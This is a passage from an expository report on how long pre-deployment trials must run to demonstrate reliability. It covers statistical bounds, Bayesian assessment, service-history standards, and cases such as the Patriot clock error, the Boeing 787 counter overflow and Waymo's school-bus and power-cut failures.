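The first locomotive arrived in 1957. By then the railways were losing money and wanted to get rid of steam quickly, so the Commission began placing bulk orders, some for designs that had barely run, before the trial could produce much evidence.

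One of the worst designs was a medium-power locomotive from the North British Locomotive Company. The pilot scheme included ten, but British Railways ended up with 58. They broke down so often that it fitted 20 of them with different engines, and it had withdrawn the whole class by the end of 1971, although locomotives of this kind should have lasted for decades. The faults were frequent and appeared early, so the trial as originally planned would probably have prevented most of the additional orders.

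The scheme did work for some designs. The railway bought 20 locomotives from Metropolitan-Vickers, found their engines unreliable and ordered no more. English Electric's small freight locomotive did well, and the railway eventually bought 228.

Even a full three-year trial, from 1957 to 1960, might well have missed a fault in another design, built by Brush. These locomotives ran fairly well at first, and British Railways bought 263. After several years of service their engines began to suffer from metal fatigue, and between 1964 and 1969 the railway replaced the engines. Finding such wear-out faults takes a long trial of a few units, or a laboratory test that ages the engine faster.

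### The F-35 fighter

The US Department of Defense overlapped production and testing of the F-35 fighter, an approach called concurrency. The aircraft first flew in December 2006, and the department signed the first production contract in 2007, before most of the flight testing. It approved full-rate production in March 2024, after Lockheed Martin had delivered roughly 1,000 aircraft.

Testers kept finding faults that the manufacturer then had to correct on finished aircraft as well as new ones. In November 2010, for example, a major structural part cracked on a ground-test airframe of the version that can land vertically, after about 1,500 of a planned 16,000 hours of simulated flying. A 300-hour flying trial would have ended long before the crack appeared. If the manufacturer had delayed bulk production until the ground tests were further along, it would have built fewer aircraft with the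 weak part.

In 2013 congressional auditors reported that modifying aircraft from the first ten production batches was estimated to cost about $1.7 billion. The year before, Frank Kendall, then the department's acting head of procurement, had called starting production so early "acquisition malpractice".

The repair bill was large, but it was less than half of one per cent of the programme's expected purchase cost of nearly $400 billion. Waiting would have had costs too, since the armed forces would have kept older aircraft for longer and the manufacturer would have had to slow or stop its factories. The repair bill alone is therefore not enough to show that concurrency was a mistake. It also leaves out the time aircraft spent being modified and the missions they could not fly during that time.

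The case for a trial before mass production is stronger when repairs are expensive and many early faults are likely. Both were true of the F-35, which combined a great deal of new technology in three versions of one aircraft.

### The missing record of successful trials

These cases can't show how often trials succeed. An accident or a grounding produces a public investigation, whereas a manufacturer that finds a fault during a trial usually just fixes it. Anyone who looks only at famous failures will therefore see many faults that trials missed and very few that they caught.

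The Eclipse provides a rare example of the second kind. During its voluntary trial, crews repeatedly saw a wing-flap failure warning after starting the engines. Eclipse traced the warnings to a software error, gave pilots a temporary procedure and then fixed the software. The FAA found only one such warning among the later service reports. This is public only because complaints from FAA employees and whistleblowers about the jet's certification led to the special review.

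The FAA allowed an extra 10 per cent of flying for failures during a trial, which also suggests that trials find some faults, but the figure does not show how serious those faults are or whether other tests would have caught them. The prospect of a trial may also help if it leads manufacturers to fix known weaknesses early to avoid an embarrassing delay.

Comparing exempt aircraft with those that flew a trial would help only a little, because the exempt ones are smaller and simpler. Regulators would help more by publishing a log of each trial that lists every fault, its severity and the hour it appeared. A 150-hour minimum would look longer than necessary if most serious faults appeared in the first 60 hours, and too short if crews were still finding them at hour 140.

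## How long must a trial run to show that a failure is rare?

A trial without a failure supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 3 divided by the length of the trial. After 300 hours without a failure, an aircraft maker can claim a rate below one failure per 100 hours. It can't claim a lower rate from the trial alone, even if the aircraft is in fact far more reliable.

The rule assumes that failures occur at random, at a constant average rate *r*. The chance of no failures during an exposure *T* is then e<sup>−*rT*</sup>, the formula behind the earlier estimate for the 787's batteries. Suppose a regulator wants to stop designs that fail more often than some limit. A design right at the limit could still pass by luck, so the trial must be long enough to keep that chance down to 5 per cent. Because e<sup>−3</sup> is almost exactly 0.05, *rT* must be 3, which makes the trial length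 3/*r*. A failure-free trial of length *T* therefore supports the claim that *r* is below 3/*T* with 95 per cent confidence.

Here, "95 per cent confidence" means that a design worse than the limit would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of passing. It does not mean that a design which passed has a 95 per cent chance of being good. If a factory produced only bad designs, a few would pass by luck, and all of those would be bad.

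A regulator who wants 99 per cent confidence has to replace the 3 with 4.6, and 90 per cent confidence needs only 2.3.

### What a failure does to the sum

A trial with one failure can still support the same claim as a failure-free trial, but it must run longer. The chance of seeing at most one failure is e<sup>−*rT*</sup>(1 + *rT*), which falls to 5 per cent when *rT* is 4.74. If the regulator allows two failures, *rT* has to be 6.30. So a trial that may include one failure must run 58 per cent longer than a failure-free one, and a trial that may include two must run slightly more than twice as long.

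| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Hours needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures | Time for 1,000 aircraft to fly the failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 474 | 630 | 18 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 | 30 hours |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 47.4 million | 63 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 4.74 billion | 6.3 billion | 342 years |

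The last column assumes that all 1,000 aircraft fly continuously. The third row is Boeing's prediction for the 787's battery cells, and the fourth is the target for flight-control systems that Littlewood cites.

The regulator must decide before the trial begins how many failures to allow. Suppose it plans a failure-free trial but extends it to the one-failure length after a failure. A design whose failure rate is exactly at the limit then has two ways to pass, which raises its chance of passing from 5 to about 7.6 per cent. The columns for one and two failures also apply only if nobody repairs the fault. After a software repair, Littlewood's conservative approach is to restart the trial from zero.

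Testing can show that a system meets a modest reliability target. The protection system at Sizewell B had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. Demonstrating this takes about 3,000 failure-free demands at 95 per cent confidence, or 4,600 at 99 per cent. A simulator that produced one realistic demand every ten minutes could run the 3,000 in three weeks.

### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published the best-known use of this calculation. They asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. RAND started from the American rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*). Three divided by that rate is about 275 million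 miles, all of which the cars would have to drive without a death.

A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would need about twelve and a half years. Showing that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would take 27.5 billion miles.

Google had cited 1.4 million miles of road testing in evidence to the US Congress. Even with no deaths, that distance would have supported only a claim that the death rate was below one per 470,000 miles or so, a limit roughly 200 times the human rate. The self-driving company Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles by 2020, according to *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), but that was still less than a tenth of RAND's distance.

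RAND's number depends on the death rate in a particular year and covers only deaths. Injuries and minor collisions are far more common, so a company can learn something useful about their rates much sooner.

Airlines count even more common events, tracking single engine shutdowns to judge the risk of losing both engines. The obvious counterpart for self-driving cars is the disengagement, in which a human driver takes over. Zhao and colleagues fitted statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagement data and found the models potentially useful for planning tests. But they considered it wrong, and potentially dangerous, to treat the disengagement rate as a measure of safety. As a car improves, the driver may trust it more and pay less attention, so takeovers could become rarer partly because drivers miss moments when they should intervene. A company judged on this rate would also have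 a reason to reduce takeovers rather than accidents.

### The 1993 arguments

Software specialists had met the same problem earlier, with aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they began their work because some safety-critical systems were required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Their 1993 paper and another that year by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that nobody could show this by testing.

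Butler and Finelli first considered testing a program only by feeding it inputs and checking its outputs, which would take the billions of hours shown in the table. They then asked whether knowledge of the system's structure could shorten the testing, and concluded that it couldn't.

Redundancy is the obvious remedy. Suppose two separately written programs each fail on 1 flight in 100,000. If they fail independently, both fail on the same flight only once in 10 billion flights. About 300,000 failure-free flights are enough to support the 1-in-100,000 rate for each program. A trial of that length is feasible, so redundancy seems to solve the problem as long as the failures are independent.

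As with twin engines, though, multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent, which also needs evidence. If 1 in 1,000 of the first program's failures also affects the second, both fail together once in 100 million flights, a hundred times the rate obtained by multiplying. To rule out that much overlap, engineers would have to observe about 3,000 failures of the first program without the second failing at the same time. At one failure per 100,000 flights, that would take 300 million flights.

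In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment on 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written separately. In a million tests, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, since people tend to find the same parts of a problem hard.

Littlewood and Strigini asked what to expect from a system after a failure-free period. They used Bayesian inference, which starts with a "prior" (a statement of how likely each possible failure rate is before the test) and updates it with the results. To represent having no prior knowledge, one can treat all failure rates as equally likely at the start. A failure-free period *T* makes the high rates implausible, and averaging over the rates that remain gives a probability of *T*/(*T* + *t*) that the system will get through a further period *t* without a failure.

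A system that has run for some time without a failure has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without one. An aircraft that has flown 150 hours without a failure has an even chance of flying another 150 without one, and about a 9 per cent chance of flying another 1,500. For an even chance of a billion more hours without a failure, it must already have flown a billion without one.

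The figure of one half depends on how one represents ignorance of the failure rate. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives low failure rates more weight and puts the chance at about 71 per cent. This higher figure still does not justify short trials, because one can predict only about as far ahead as the trial has lasted.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered evidence other than a failure-free run. One method is to record how the failure rate falls as engineers fix faults, then extrapolate the curve. But the remaining faults show up less and less often, so each improvement takes longer to observe than the last. Good engineering practice also helps, but nobody could say how much it lowers a particular product's failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought that combining such evidence would let people demonstrate higher reliability, but not as high as one failure in a billion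 hours.

Their argument doesn't rule out that such systems exist. An airliner's flight-control software may well be that reliable, but its makers can't prove it before the aircraft enters service.

### What fills the gap

Regulators certify such systems anyway, so they must rely mostly on evidence other than testing. Much of this evidence is about the design and includes written requirements, reviews, analysis of how each part could fail, and sometimes mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The main standards of this kind for airborne software, DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, require more of this work when the consequences of failure are worse.

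Redundancy also helps, although redundant systems may not fail independently. The strongest version pairs a complicated system with a simple one that works differently. A self-driving car might have a separate safety subsystem used only to bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can check such a simple subsystem much more thoroughly than the learned driving software.

All this gives an assessor some belief about the failure rate before the trial begins. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial figure could come from the fraction of earlier systems checked in the same way that later proved free of safety faults, "tempered with some prudence" about the quality of the records. The next question is how much this belief should shorten the trial.

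Ordinary Bayesian inference is risky here because it needs a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has beliefs that detailed, so analysts usually pick a convenient curve. When the data contain few or no failures, the shape of that curve can determine the answer.

### A worked case of conservative Bayesian inference

In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor needs to state only one or two defensible beliefs, rather than a full prior distribution. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion. If the stated beliefs and the model of failure are sound, the assessor's full prior could not have led to a worse conclusion.

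Zhao and colleagues applied the method to RAND's problem. Suppose a company designs a car to be a hundred times safer than a human driver, with 1.09 deaths per 10 billion miles instead of 1.09 per 100 million. Before road testing, an assessor is 90 per cent confident that the car meets this goal, but he has no view about what its death rate would be if it doesn't. He wants to be 95 per cent confident that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

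The method first spreads the probability in the way that makes a failure-free record the weakest evidence for the claim. It puts the whole 90 per cent exactly on the goal, because cars that only just meet the goal are less likely to have a clean record than cars that beat it. It puts the remaining 10 per cent just above the human rate, because that gives a car too dangerous for the claim to be true its best chance of a clean record.

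Only two possibilities now remain, and the miles have to separate them. Call the goal *ε*, the human rate *p* and the number of miles *n*. The odds in favour of the good car start at 9 to 1. Each mile without a death raises them a little, so that after *n* miles they are 9 × e<sup>(*p* − *ε*)*n*</sup> to 1. Confidence of 95 per cent means odds of 19 to 1, so:

*n* = ln(19/9) ÷ (*p* − *ε*) ≈ 69 million miles

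That is a quarter of RAND's figure. But an assessor who starts with 10 per cent confidence that the goal is met (odds of 1 to 9) needs 476 million miles, far more than RAND's figure. With an initial confidence of 50 per cent, the formula gives about 273 million miles, almost the same as RAND's.

An assessor who is already 95 per cent confident needs no miles at all, so any dispute will be about the initial belief. Raising that belief from 90 to 95 per cent removes the need for 69 million miles of driving, and a company can argue for those five percentage points much more easily than it can drive the distance. A regulator that accepted this method would need to examine the evidence for the initial belief at least as carefully as the test record.

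The method also cannot justify a claim that the car's failure rate is below its goal, however many miles the car drives without failure, because the assessor has said nothing about rates below the goal.

A single death would raise the distance required by Zhao and colleagues' formula from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. They assume that no car can do better than one death in a million billion miles, because even with perfect software a tyre might burst on a motorway. After a death, the least favourable assumption is that a good car is almost incapable of killing anybody, so the death strongly suggests that this car is a bad one. RAND's classical method would need about 435 million miles after one death. With a strong prior, a conservative assessor therefore needs far fewer miles than the classical method while the record is clean, but far more after a death.

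### Correlated tests

So far each mile or test has counted as separate evidence, but real tests often resemble each other. A thousand drives along the same dry road are closer to one test repeated a thousand times than to a thousand different tests.

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) works out what happens when an assessor slightly doubts that the tests are independent. The model adds one quantity, the chance that one failure is immediately followed by another. If this is higher than the overall failure rate, failures cluster and the tests are positively correlated.

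In one example, a program with an engineering goal of 1 failure in 100,000 passes 100,000 tests without a failure. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor thinks there is even a 0.35 per cent chance that the tests are positively correlated, the best bound at the same confidence is 1 in 10, which is about 2,000 times higher.

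More tests without a failure would eventually reduce confidence in the program. A program that fails once in 100,000 independent tests has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million of them. But if the test results are perfectly correlated, an unreliable program either fails every test or passes every test, so its chance of a clean record stays the same however long the testing goes on. As the record grows, the assessor therefore has to take seriously the possibility that the program is unreliable and the tests are not revealing it. All the test cases might be easy, or the equipment that checks the answers might be missing the failures.

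The problem is milder if the program might have no faults, because a perfect program would also run indefinitely without failing. Confidence then rises with testing, but only up to a limit, which is about 98.6 per cent for an assessor who began with 70 per cent confidence in perfection and 1 per cent in positive correlation.

In this model, a few isolated failures can help because they show that the tests can produce a failure and that the equipment can detect it, which rules out perfect correlation. Confidence can then approach certainty, but only after many more tests.

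An assessor doesn't have to accept these worst-case results as they stand. He could plant known faults in a copy of the program and see whether the tests find them, or check how much the test cases really differ. That would probably increase his confidence more than another 100,000 tests of the same kind.

### Standards that give credit for past service

Some standards let a manufacturer cite a product's years of past service as evidence for using it in a new role. This is a kind of retrospective trial, so the same arithmetic applies.

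IEC 61508, a general international standard for electronic safety systems, calls a product "proven in use" if the manufacturer has analysed the operating experience of a specific configuration and shown that dangerous design faults are unlikely enough for the new role. For systems that work continuously, the lowest of the standard's four reliability levels requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and the highest requires fewer than one in 100 million. By the 3/*T* rule, a manufacturer would need 300,000 failure-free hours for the lowest level and 300 million for the highest.

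The standard recommends statistical testing most strongly at the highest level, where it is hardest to do. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard says that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

In aviation, software and electronics are graded from level A, whose failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, whose failure has no effect on safety. *Software Service History Report* (Ferrell and Ferrell, 2002), a study for the FAA, describes a committee's attempt to set minimum hours of service, with more hours for more critical levels. The members could not agree, because the proposals were based on software reliability theory, a field some of them did not consider mature.

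Later documents do give numbers. *Final Report for Software Service History and Airborne Electronic Hardware Service Experience* (Mutuel, Bayle and Aime, 2016) compares several of them for the FAA and adds its own proposal, which is not FAA policy.

| Document | Applies to | Minimum service |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from EASA, the European aviation safety agency | Off-the-shelf electronic components | Level A: two years and 1 million hours in aircraft or other safety uses. Level B: two years and 100,000 such hours. Level C: 100,000 hours in any use |
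| ED-153, a European standard | Ground software for air navigation | Most critical level: no credit allowed. Second level: 8,760 hours without a failure. Third level: 4,380 hours without a failure |
| Proposal by Mutuel and colleagues | Airborne software and electronics | Level A: 1 million hours. Level B: 10,000. Level C: 100. Level D: 1 |

EASA accepts a tenth of the required safety-related hours for levels A and B if the component has also run for 10 million hours elsewhere, for example in banking or telecommunications. The two-year requirement prevents all the hours from coming from a huge number of units in a single month.

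The hours in ED-153 equal a year and half a year of continuous running, and they rest on engineering judgement. A year without a failure supports a rate below about 1 in 2,900 hours. The standard gives no credit for time in service to the most critical software, which is sensible because no service record could plausibly reach the target.

Mutuel and colleagues based their service requirements on the tolerable rate for each kind of accident, such as one in a billion hours for a catastrophe. They allowed for the fact that a component's failure only sometimes causes an accident. Their figures are consistent with an assumption that 1 failure in 1,000 causes a catastrophe. In that case the component may fail once in a million hours, and they ask for a million hours of service with no more than one failure.

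This is a good way to make an impossible requirement feasible, but it has two weaknesses. The factor of 1,000 needs its own justification, and the report acknowledges that such a factor may be difficult to derive. A million hours is also too short to give much confidence. A component that fails exactly as often as the limit allows would pass about 74 per cent of the time, and one that fails three times as often would pass about 20 per cent of the time. The record would have to cover 4.74 million hours to cut the chance of passing at the limit to 5 per cent. At level D, meeting the requirement of more than one hour gives an assessor almost no evidence.

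The proposal had also not been tried on real software, and the report used no software service records. The report says that aviation projects at the time accepted service experience only for electronic hardware at level D.

### What breaks when the assumptions fail

All these hours assume a constant failure rate, representative use and a record that includes every failure.

A system's failure rate rarely stays constant for long. If 1,000 aircraft fly 300 hours each, the combined 300,000 hours can be evidence of how reliable young aircraft are, but not of whether they will later fail from fatigue. In British Rail's Brush locomotives, fatigue took years to appear.

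For software, the failure rate changes whenever somebody alters the program or the way people use it. Ferrell and Ferrell point out that DO-178B did not specify when an update should reset the count of service hours to zero. Some statistical models reset it after every major change, while others try to adjust for the change. Zhao and colleagues consider it defensible, as a first approximation, to assume a constant rate for a self-driving car whose driving software keeps changing, if its overall safety depends mostly on a simple safety subsystem that stays the same. In other cases, the combined hours from ten successive versions do not describe any program that was actually in use.

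Service hours that don't represent the proposed use are harder to notice, because the program did run for those hours. Ferrell and Ferrell imagine a program with 10,000 copies in service, of which only 10 do work similar to the proposed use. If all the copies run continuously for a year, they accumulate 87.6 million hours, which seems to support a failure rate below 1 in 29 million hours. The 10 relevant copies account for only 87,600 of those hours, which support a rate below 1 in 29,000 hours.

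The same report cites the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, including a function that kept running for a while after lift-off because an older launch sequence had once required it. Ariane 5 flew differently, so the function encountered a value it couldn't handle. The backup computer shut down, the main one sent faulty data, and the rocket veered off course and destroyed itself. Every successful Ariane 4 flight had counted as evidence for this software, but none had tested it under Ariane 5's flight conditions. Even if a system is tried in its intended use, a rare and dangerous condition may never occur during the trial, however many hours it lasts.

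Unnoticed failures weaken the claim a trial can support. If people record only a fraction *q* of the failures, a record with no failures supports a rate below 3/(*qT*) rather than 3/*T*. If they record one failure in ten, a million hours with no recorded failures support the same bound as 100,000 hours in which every failure would have been recorded.

Failures can go unrecorded in many ways. According to Ferrell and Ferrell, users find a way around a problem and stop reporting it, and suppliers may log a repeated fault once or classify it as a user's mistake. A well-designed computer may also correct a program's errors before anybody sees them, so the program's record overstates how reliable it will be when it moves to a machine without that protection. An assessor can check whether the fault log roughly agrees with the number of service calls and warranty claims, but this does not work for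 a program that produces wrong answers without warning. If nobody can tell that an answer is wrong, *q* is zero, and no number of hours supports any claim.

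## How can a trial cover conditions that seldom occur?

A trial can show how a system handles a power cut only if the power fails during the trial. If a condition arises at random about once a year at a site, a 30-day trial there has about an 8 per cent chance of encountering it (1 − e<sup>−30/365</sup>). The trial would have to last about three years to have a 95 per cent chance, by the same arithmetic as the 3/*T* rule for failures.

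A rare condition may have to occur many times during a trial to reveal a failure. If the system fails on a fraction *p* of those occasions, the trial needs about 3/*p* of them for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. A system that mishandles one power cut in ten would need to go through about 30 power cuts, which would take 30 years at a site that has one a year.

Extra sites shorten the wait for a rare condition only if it arises independently at each. Thirty-six sites in different parts of a country accumulate almost three years of experience in 30 days, but if they are all in one city, they may all lose power on the same evening, so for this purpose they are little better than one site. Some conditions are also seasonal. A July trial in Boston will almost certainly encounter no snow, however many vehicles it includes.

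### Faults that need a long uninterrupted run

Some faults appear only after a machine has run for a long time without a restart. The Boeing 787 had one in its generator control software. According to an FAA directive in the Federal Register (2015), a counter in each generator control unit would overflow after 248 days of continuous power, putting the unit into a failsafe mode. If the four main units had been switched on at the same time, they would all enter that mode together, and the aircraft would lose all its alternating-current power, even in flight.

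The directive does not give the counter's size, but 248 days matches a common design, a signed 32-bit counter that adds one every hundredth of a second. Its maximum value is 2<sup>31</sup> − 1, or 2,147,483,647, which it reaches after 21,474,836 seconds, or 248.55 days.

A 300-hour trial covers at most 12.5 days of continuous power, so it could not have shown the fault. A bigger fleet would not have helped, because a thousand aircraft that each power down once a week accumulate nearly 9 million hours in a year without any of their counters passing 3 per cent of its limit. A single aircraft left powered on for 249 days would be certain to show the fault.

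Boeing found the problem in a laboratory test, more than three years after it delivered the first 787. The FAA told airlines to power each aircraft down at least every 120 days, which took about an hour of work. If an airline missed one power-down, the next would still come at 240 days, eight days before the problem would occur. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced the repeated power-downs with a requirement to install new software.

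A clock error in the American Patriot air-defence system grew the longer the system ran. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, explains that the system counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision when it converted the count for its calculations. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, and the computer could keep only 24 binary digits. GAO's figures imply an error of about 95 billionths of a second per tick. This shifted the area where the radar looked for an incoming missile by about 7 metres after one hour and by 687 metres after 100 hours.

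A hundred Patriot missile batteries that each run for an hour have the same total operating time as one that runs for 100 hours. Each of the hundred would be off by 7 metres and could still track its target, but the single battery would lose its target because the system failed after about 20 hours of continuous use.

The designers of the Patriot missile system had expected a battery to operate for only a few hours in one place, to avoid detection. But during the Gulf War, batteries guarded fixed sites. On 25 February 1991, a battery at Dhahran, in Saudi Arabia, had been running for over 100 hours when it failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The missile hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers.

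The US Army already had enough evidence to predict this failure. Two weeks earlier it had received Israeli recordings that showed a 20 per cent shift after eight hours. The shift grew in proportion to running time and the system lost its targets at 50 per cent, so the limit was about 20 hours. Army officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a stretch, and did not work out the limit. They warned users about "very long run times" without giving a figure. Corrected software reached Dhahran the day after the attack. Switching the system off and on again, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset the clock.

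A short trial can therefore reveal a gradual fault if engineers measure the trend rather than just count failures. A counter overflow happens without such a trend. Engineers can test for one quickly by starting the counter just below its limit, but only if they suspect that particular counter. A more general precaution is to run at least one unit without a restart throughout the trial, and then to forbid units in service from running longer than that between restarts.

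### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis began to pass stopped school buses when the company already had far more experience than any trial would be likely to require. Its system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that October, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a notice from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. On 22 September, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for a bus with flashing red lights, then drove around the front of it, near students getting off.

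Waymo's recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), gives the cause. The cars had long had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicted what other road users would do, and afterwards the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and made it drive on.

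On this account, all of the 100 million miles came from versions without the fault. Waymo lacked experience with the new version around stopped school buses, and did not deploy it widely until mid-September. The release may not explain every violation, though. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, some of which may predate the release.

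Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. It linked 12 police citations over about seven weeks to a fault that made the cars pass the buses improperly. If "thousands" means 2,000, that is about one citation per 1,200 encounters, so a trial would need about 3,500 encounters for a 95 per cent chance of at least one citation. The whole fleet of 3,067 cars would have that many in under two weeks, but a trial of 100 cars would need about a year. The true failure rate was probably higher, since many violations would have gone unrecorded, so a well-monitored trial could have been shorter.

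Waymo sent corrected software to all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. By the same rough estimate, Waymo would have needed about 35,000 encounters without a citation, or four months of driving, to support a claim that the correction had cut the rate tenfold.

The violations continued on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it. The failure involved human error as well as software, so a trial of the software alone could have missed it.

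In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the correction. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This is encouraging, but those eight months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

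### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and several Waymos stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, although they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The company introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they worked during smaller power cuts. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions in one day during a larger power cut. But so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

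The missing condition was thus many dark lights at the same time. Suppose a company's remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute. If 90 requests arrive every minute, nobody waits for long. At 150 a minute, the queue grows by 50 every minute, and after an hour 3,000 requests are waiting. A trial could include a hundred dark lights on a hundred different days without revealing this problem.

The cars also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, which studies technology and law, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first. This may be difficult for a system that treats every car as independent.

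Waymo paused its service in the area and told its cars to pull over. It then began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts, so that the cars could cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would revise its emergency procedures. Waymo still needed these preparations after the 100 million miles, because almost none of those miles were driven during a citywide emergency.

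### Counting conditions as well as hours

A regulator could require a trial to continue until the system has encountered each condition on a list a set number of times. For a self-driving taxi, the list might include 3,000 stopped school buses, 300 dark traffic lights and 30 nights of heavy rain. Each number would depend on the failure rate that the regulator could tolerate in that condition.

*Tests and Audit Requirements*, by Régnier, Girard-Satabin and colleagues, gives an example of such a list for an automated city shuttle, including narrow roads, congestion, light and heavy rain, day and night, and every kind of urban road sign. One demonstration in the same French project left out roundabouts and U-turns because its test track had none. This is reasonable for a demonstration, but approving the shuttle for roundabouts on that basis would be a mistake.

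Aviation trials already work partly in this way, and the airspeed fault that the Eclipse 500's dry-weather flights missed shows why.

One problem is that a trial must cover combinations of conditions, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, suggest assessing a car's safety monitor within an "operational slice", such as city driving by day, on dry roads, at junctions with traffic lights, between 10 and 15 metres per second. In their invented example, one slice contains 50,000 decisions, which is plenty. But if each of those five features had four possible values, there would be 1,024 slices. If 50,000 decisions were spread evenly across them, each would have about 49, enough to support only a claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 16.

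The records also have to be detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad found that even an assessor who is trying to be cautious can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if the log records that a monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

The main weakness of any list of conditions is that somebody has to think of each one. Before December 2025, a careful author would probably have included a dark traffic light, and Waymo's cars would have met that requirement. It would have been much less obvious to include a case with enough dark traffic lights to overwhelm the remote staff.

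### Going to the conditions, or creating them

A seasonal minimum requires a trial to last through a winter, a rainy season or a school term. It might have slightly improved the chance of catching the 787's winter battery failures. But a single winter may be mild. If a dangerous cold spell occurs in one winter in four, a trial must run for 11 winters to have a 95 per cent chance of including one.

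Travelling to a place where a condition is common is often quicker than waiting for it to occur. An aircraft maker can fly a plane to a cold airport, and a taxi company can send cars to a city with snow. Geographic minimums require trials in varied places like these. But places differ in many ways at once, so success on snowy roads in one city may not carry over to another with steeper hills or different snowploughs.

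Engineers can also create the condition deliberately, for example by switching off a traffic light on a closed road or feeding a computer a false sensor reading. Causing faults on purpose is called fault injection. The rate of failures in service is the rate at which the condition arises multiplied by the chance *p* that the system then fails. Fault injection can save a great deal of time because it lets engineers estimate *p* without waiting for the condition to arise.

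Suppose each site has one power cut a year, and engineers stage 3,000 power cuts without a failure. This supports the claim that *p*, the probability that the system fails during a power cut, is below 1 in 1,000, and so that power cuts cause less than one failure per 1,000 years at each site. Waiting for 3,000 natural power cuts would take 3,000 site-years.

But a staged fault may differ from the real one, as it did in Boeing's tests of the 737 MAX. If the 3,000 staged power cuts all leave the telephone network working, they provide little evidence about a real power cut that also takes down the network. Records from service can help. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that in December 2025 Waymo and the Austin school district discussed collecting data on different patterns of bus lights. Such data could make staged encounters with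 school buses more realistic.

### Accelerated tests and simulation

An accelerated test of software includes difficult cases more often than they occur in ordinary use, then corrects the results for the difference. Statisticians call this importance sampling. If another car cuts in sharply about once in every 10,000 miles of ordinary driving, engineers can make it happen every 100 miles in the test. They then count each failure it causes as a hundredth of a failure when they estimate the failure rate for ordinary driving.

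The correction depends on knowing how often the difficult case occurs. If cars actually cut in every 1,000 miles, the estimated failure rate from this cause is ten times too low. Salako and Muhammad note that such methods typically need detailed data or a validated model of the traffic. An accelerated test also provides no evidence about cases that nobody thought to include.

Simulation makes such tests cheap and allows experiments that would be impossible in public. A company could darken every traffic light in a simulated city and see how long a thousand cars wait for help. The simulation would have to include the remote staff as well as the cars and roads to reveal the backlog, which a realistic model of a single car would not have shown.

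Simulations also help to interpret what happened in real trials. If a car brakes and nothing goes wrong, the record does not show whether it had to brake. Analysts can simulate what would have happened if it had not braked, but they have to make assumptions about how other drivers would have behaved, so the result can be wrong even when the recording is perfect.

### Estimating what remains unseen

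A trial's log contains some evidence about situations that have not yet occurred during the trial. If new kinds of event still appear every day, there are probably many more to come.

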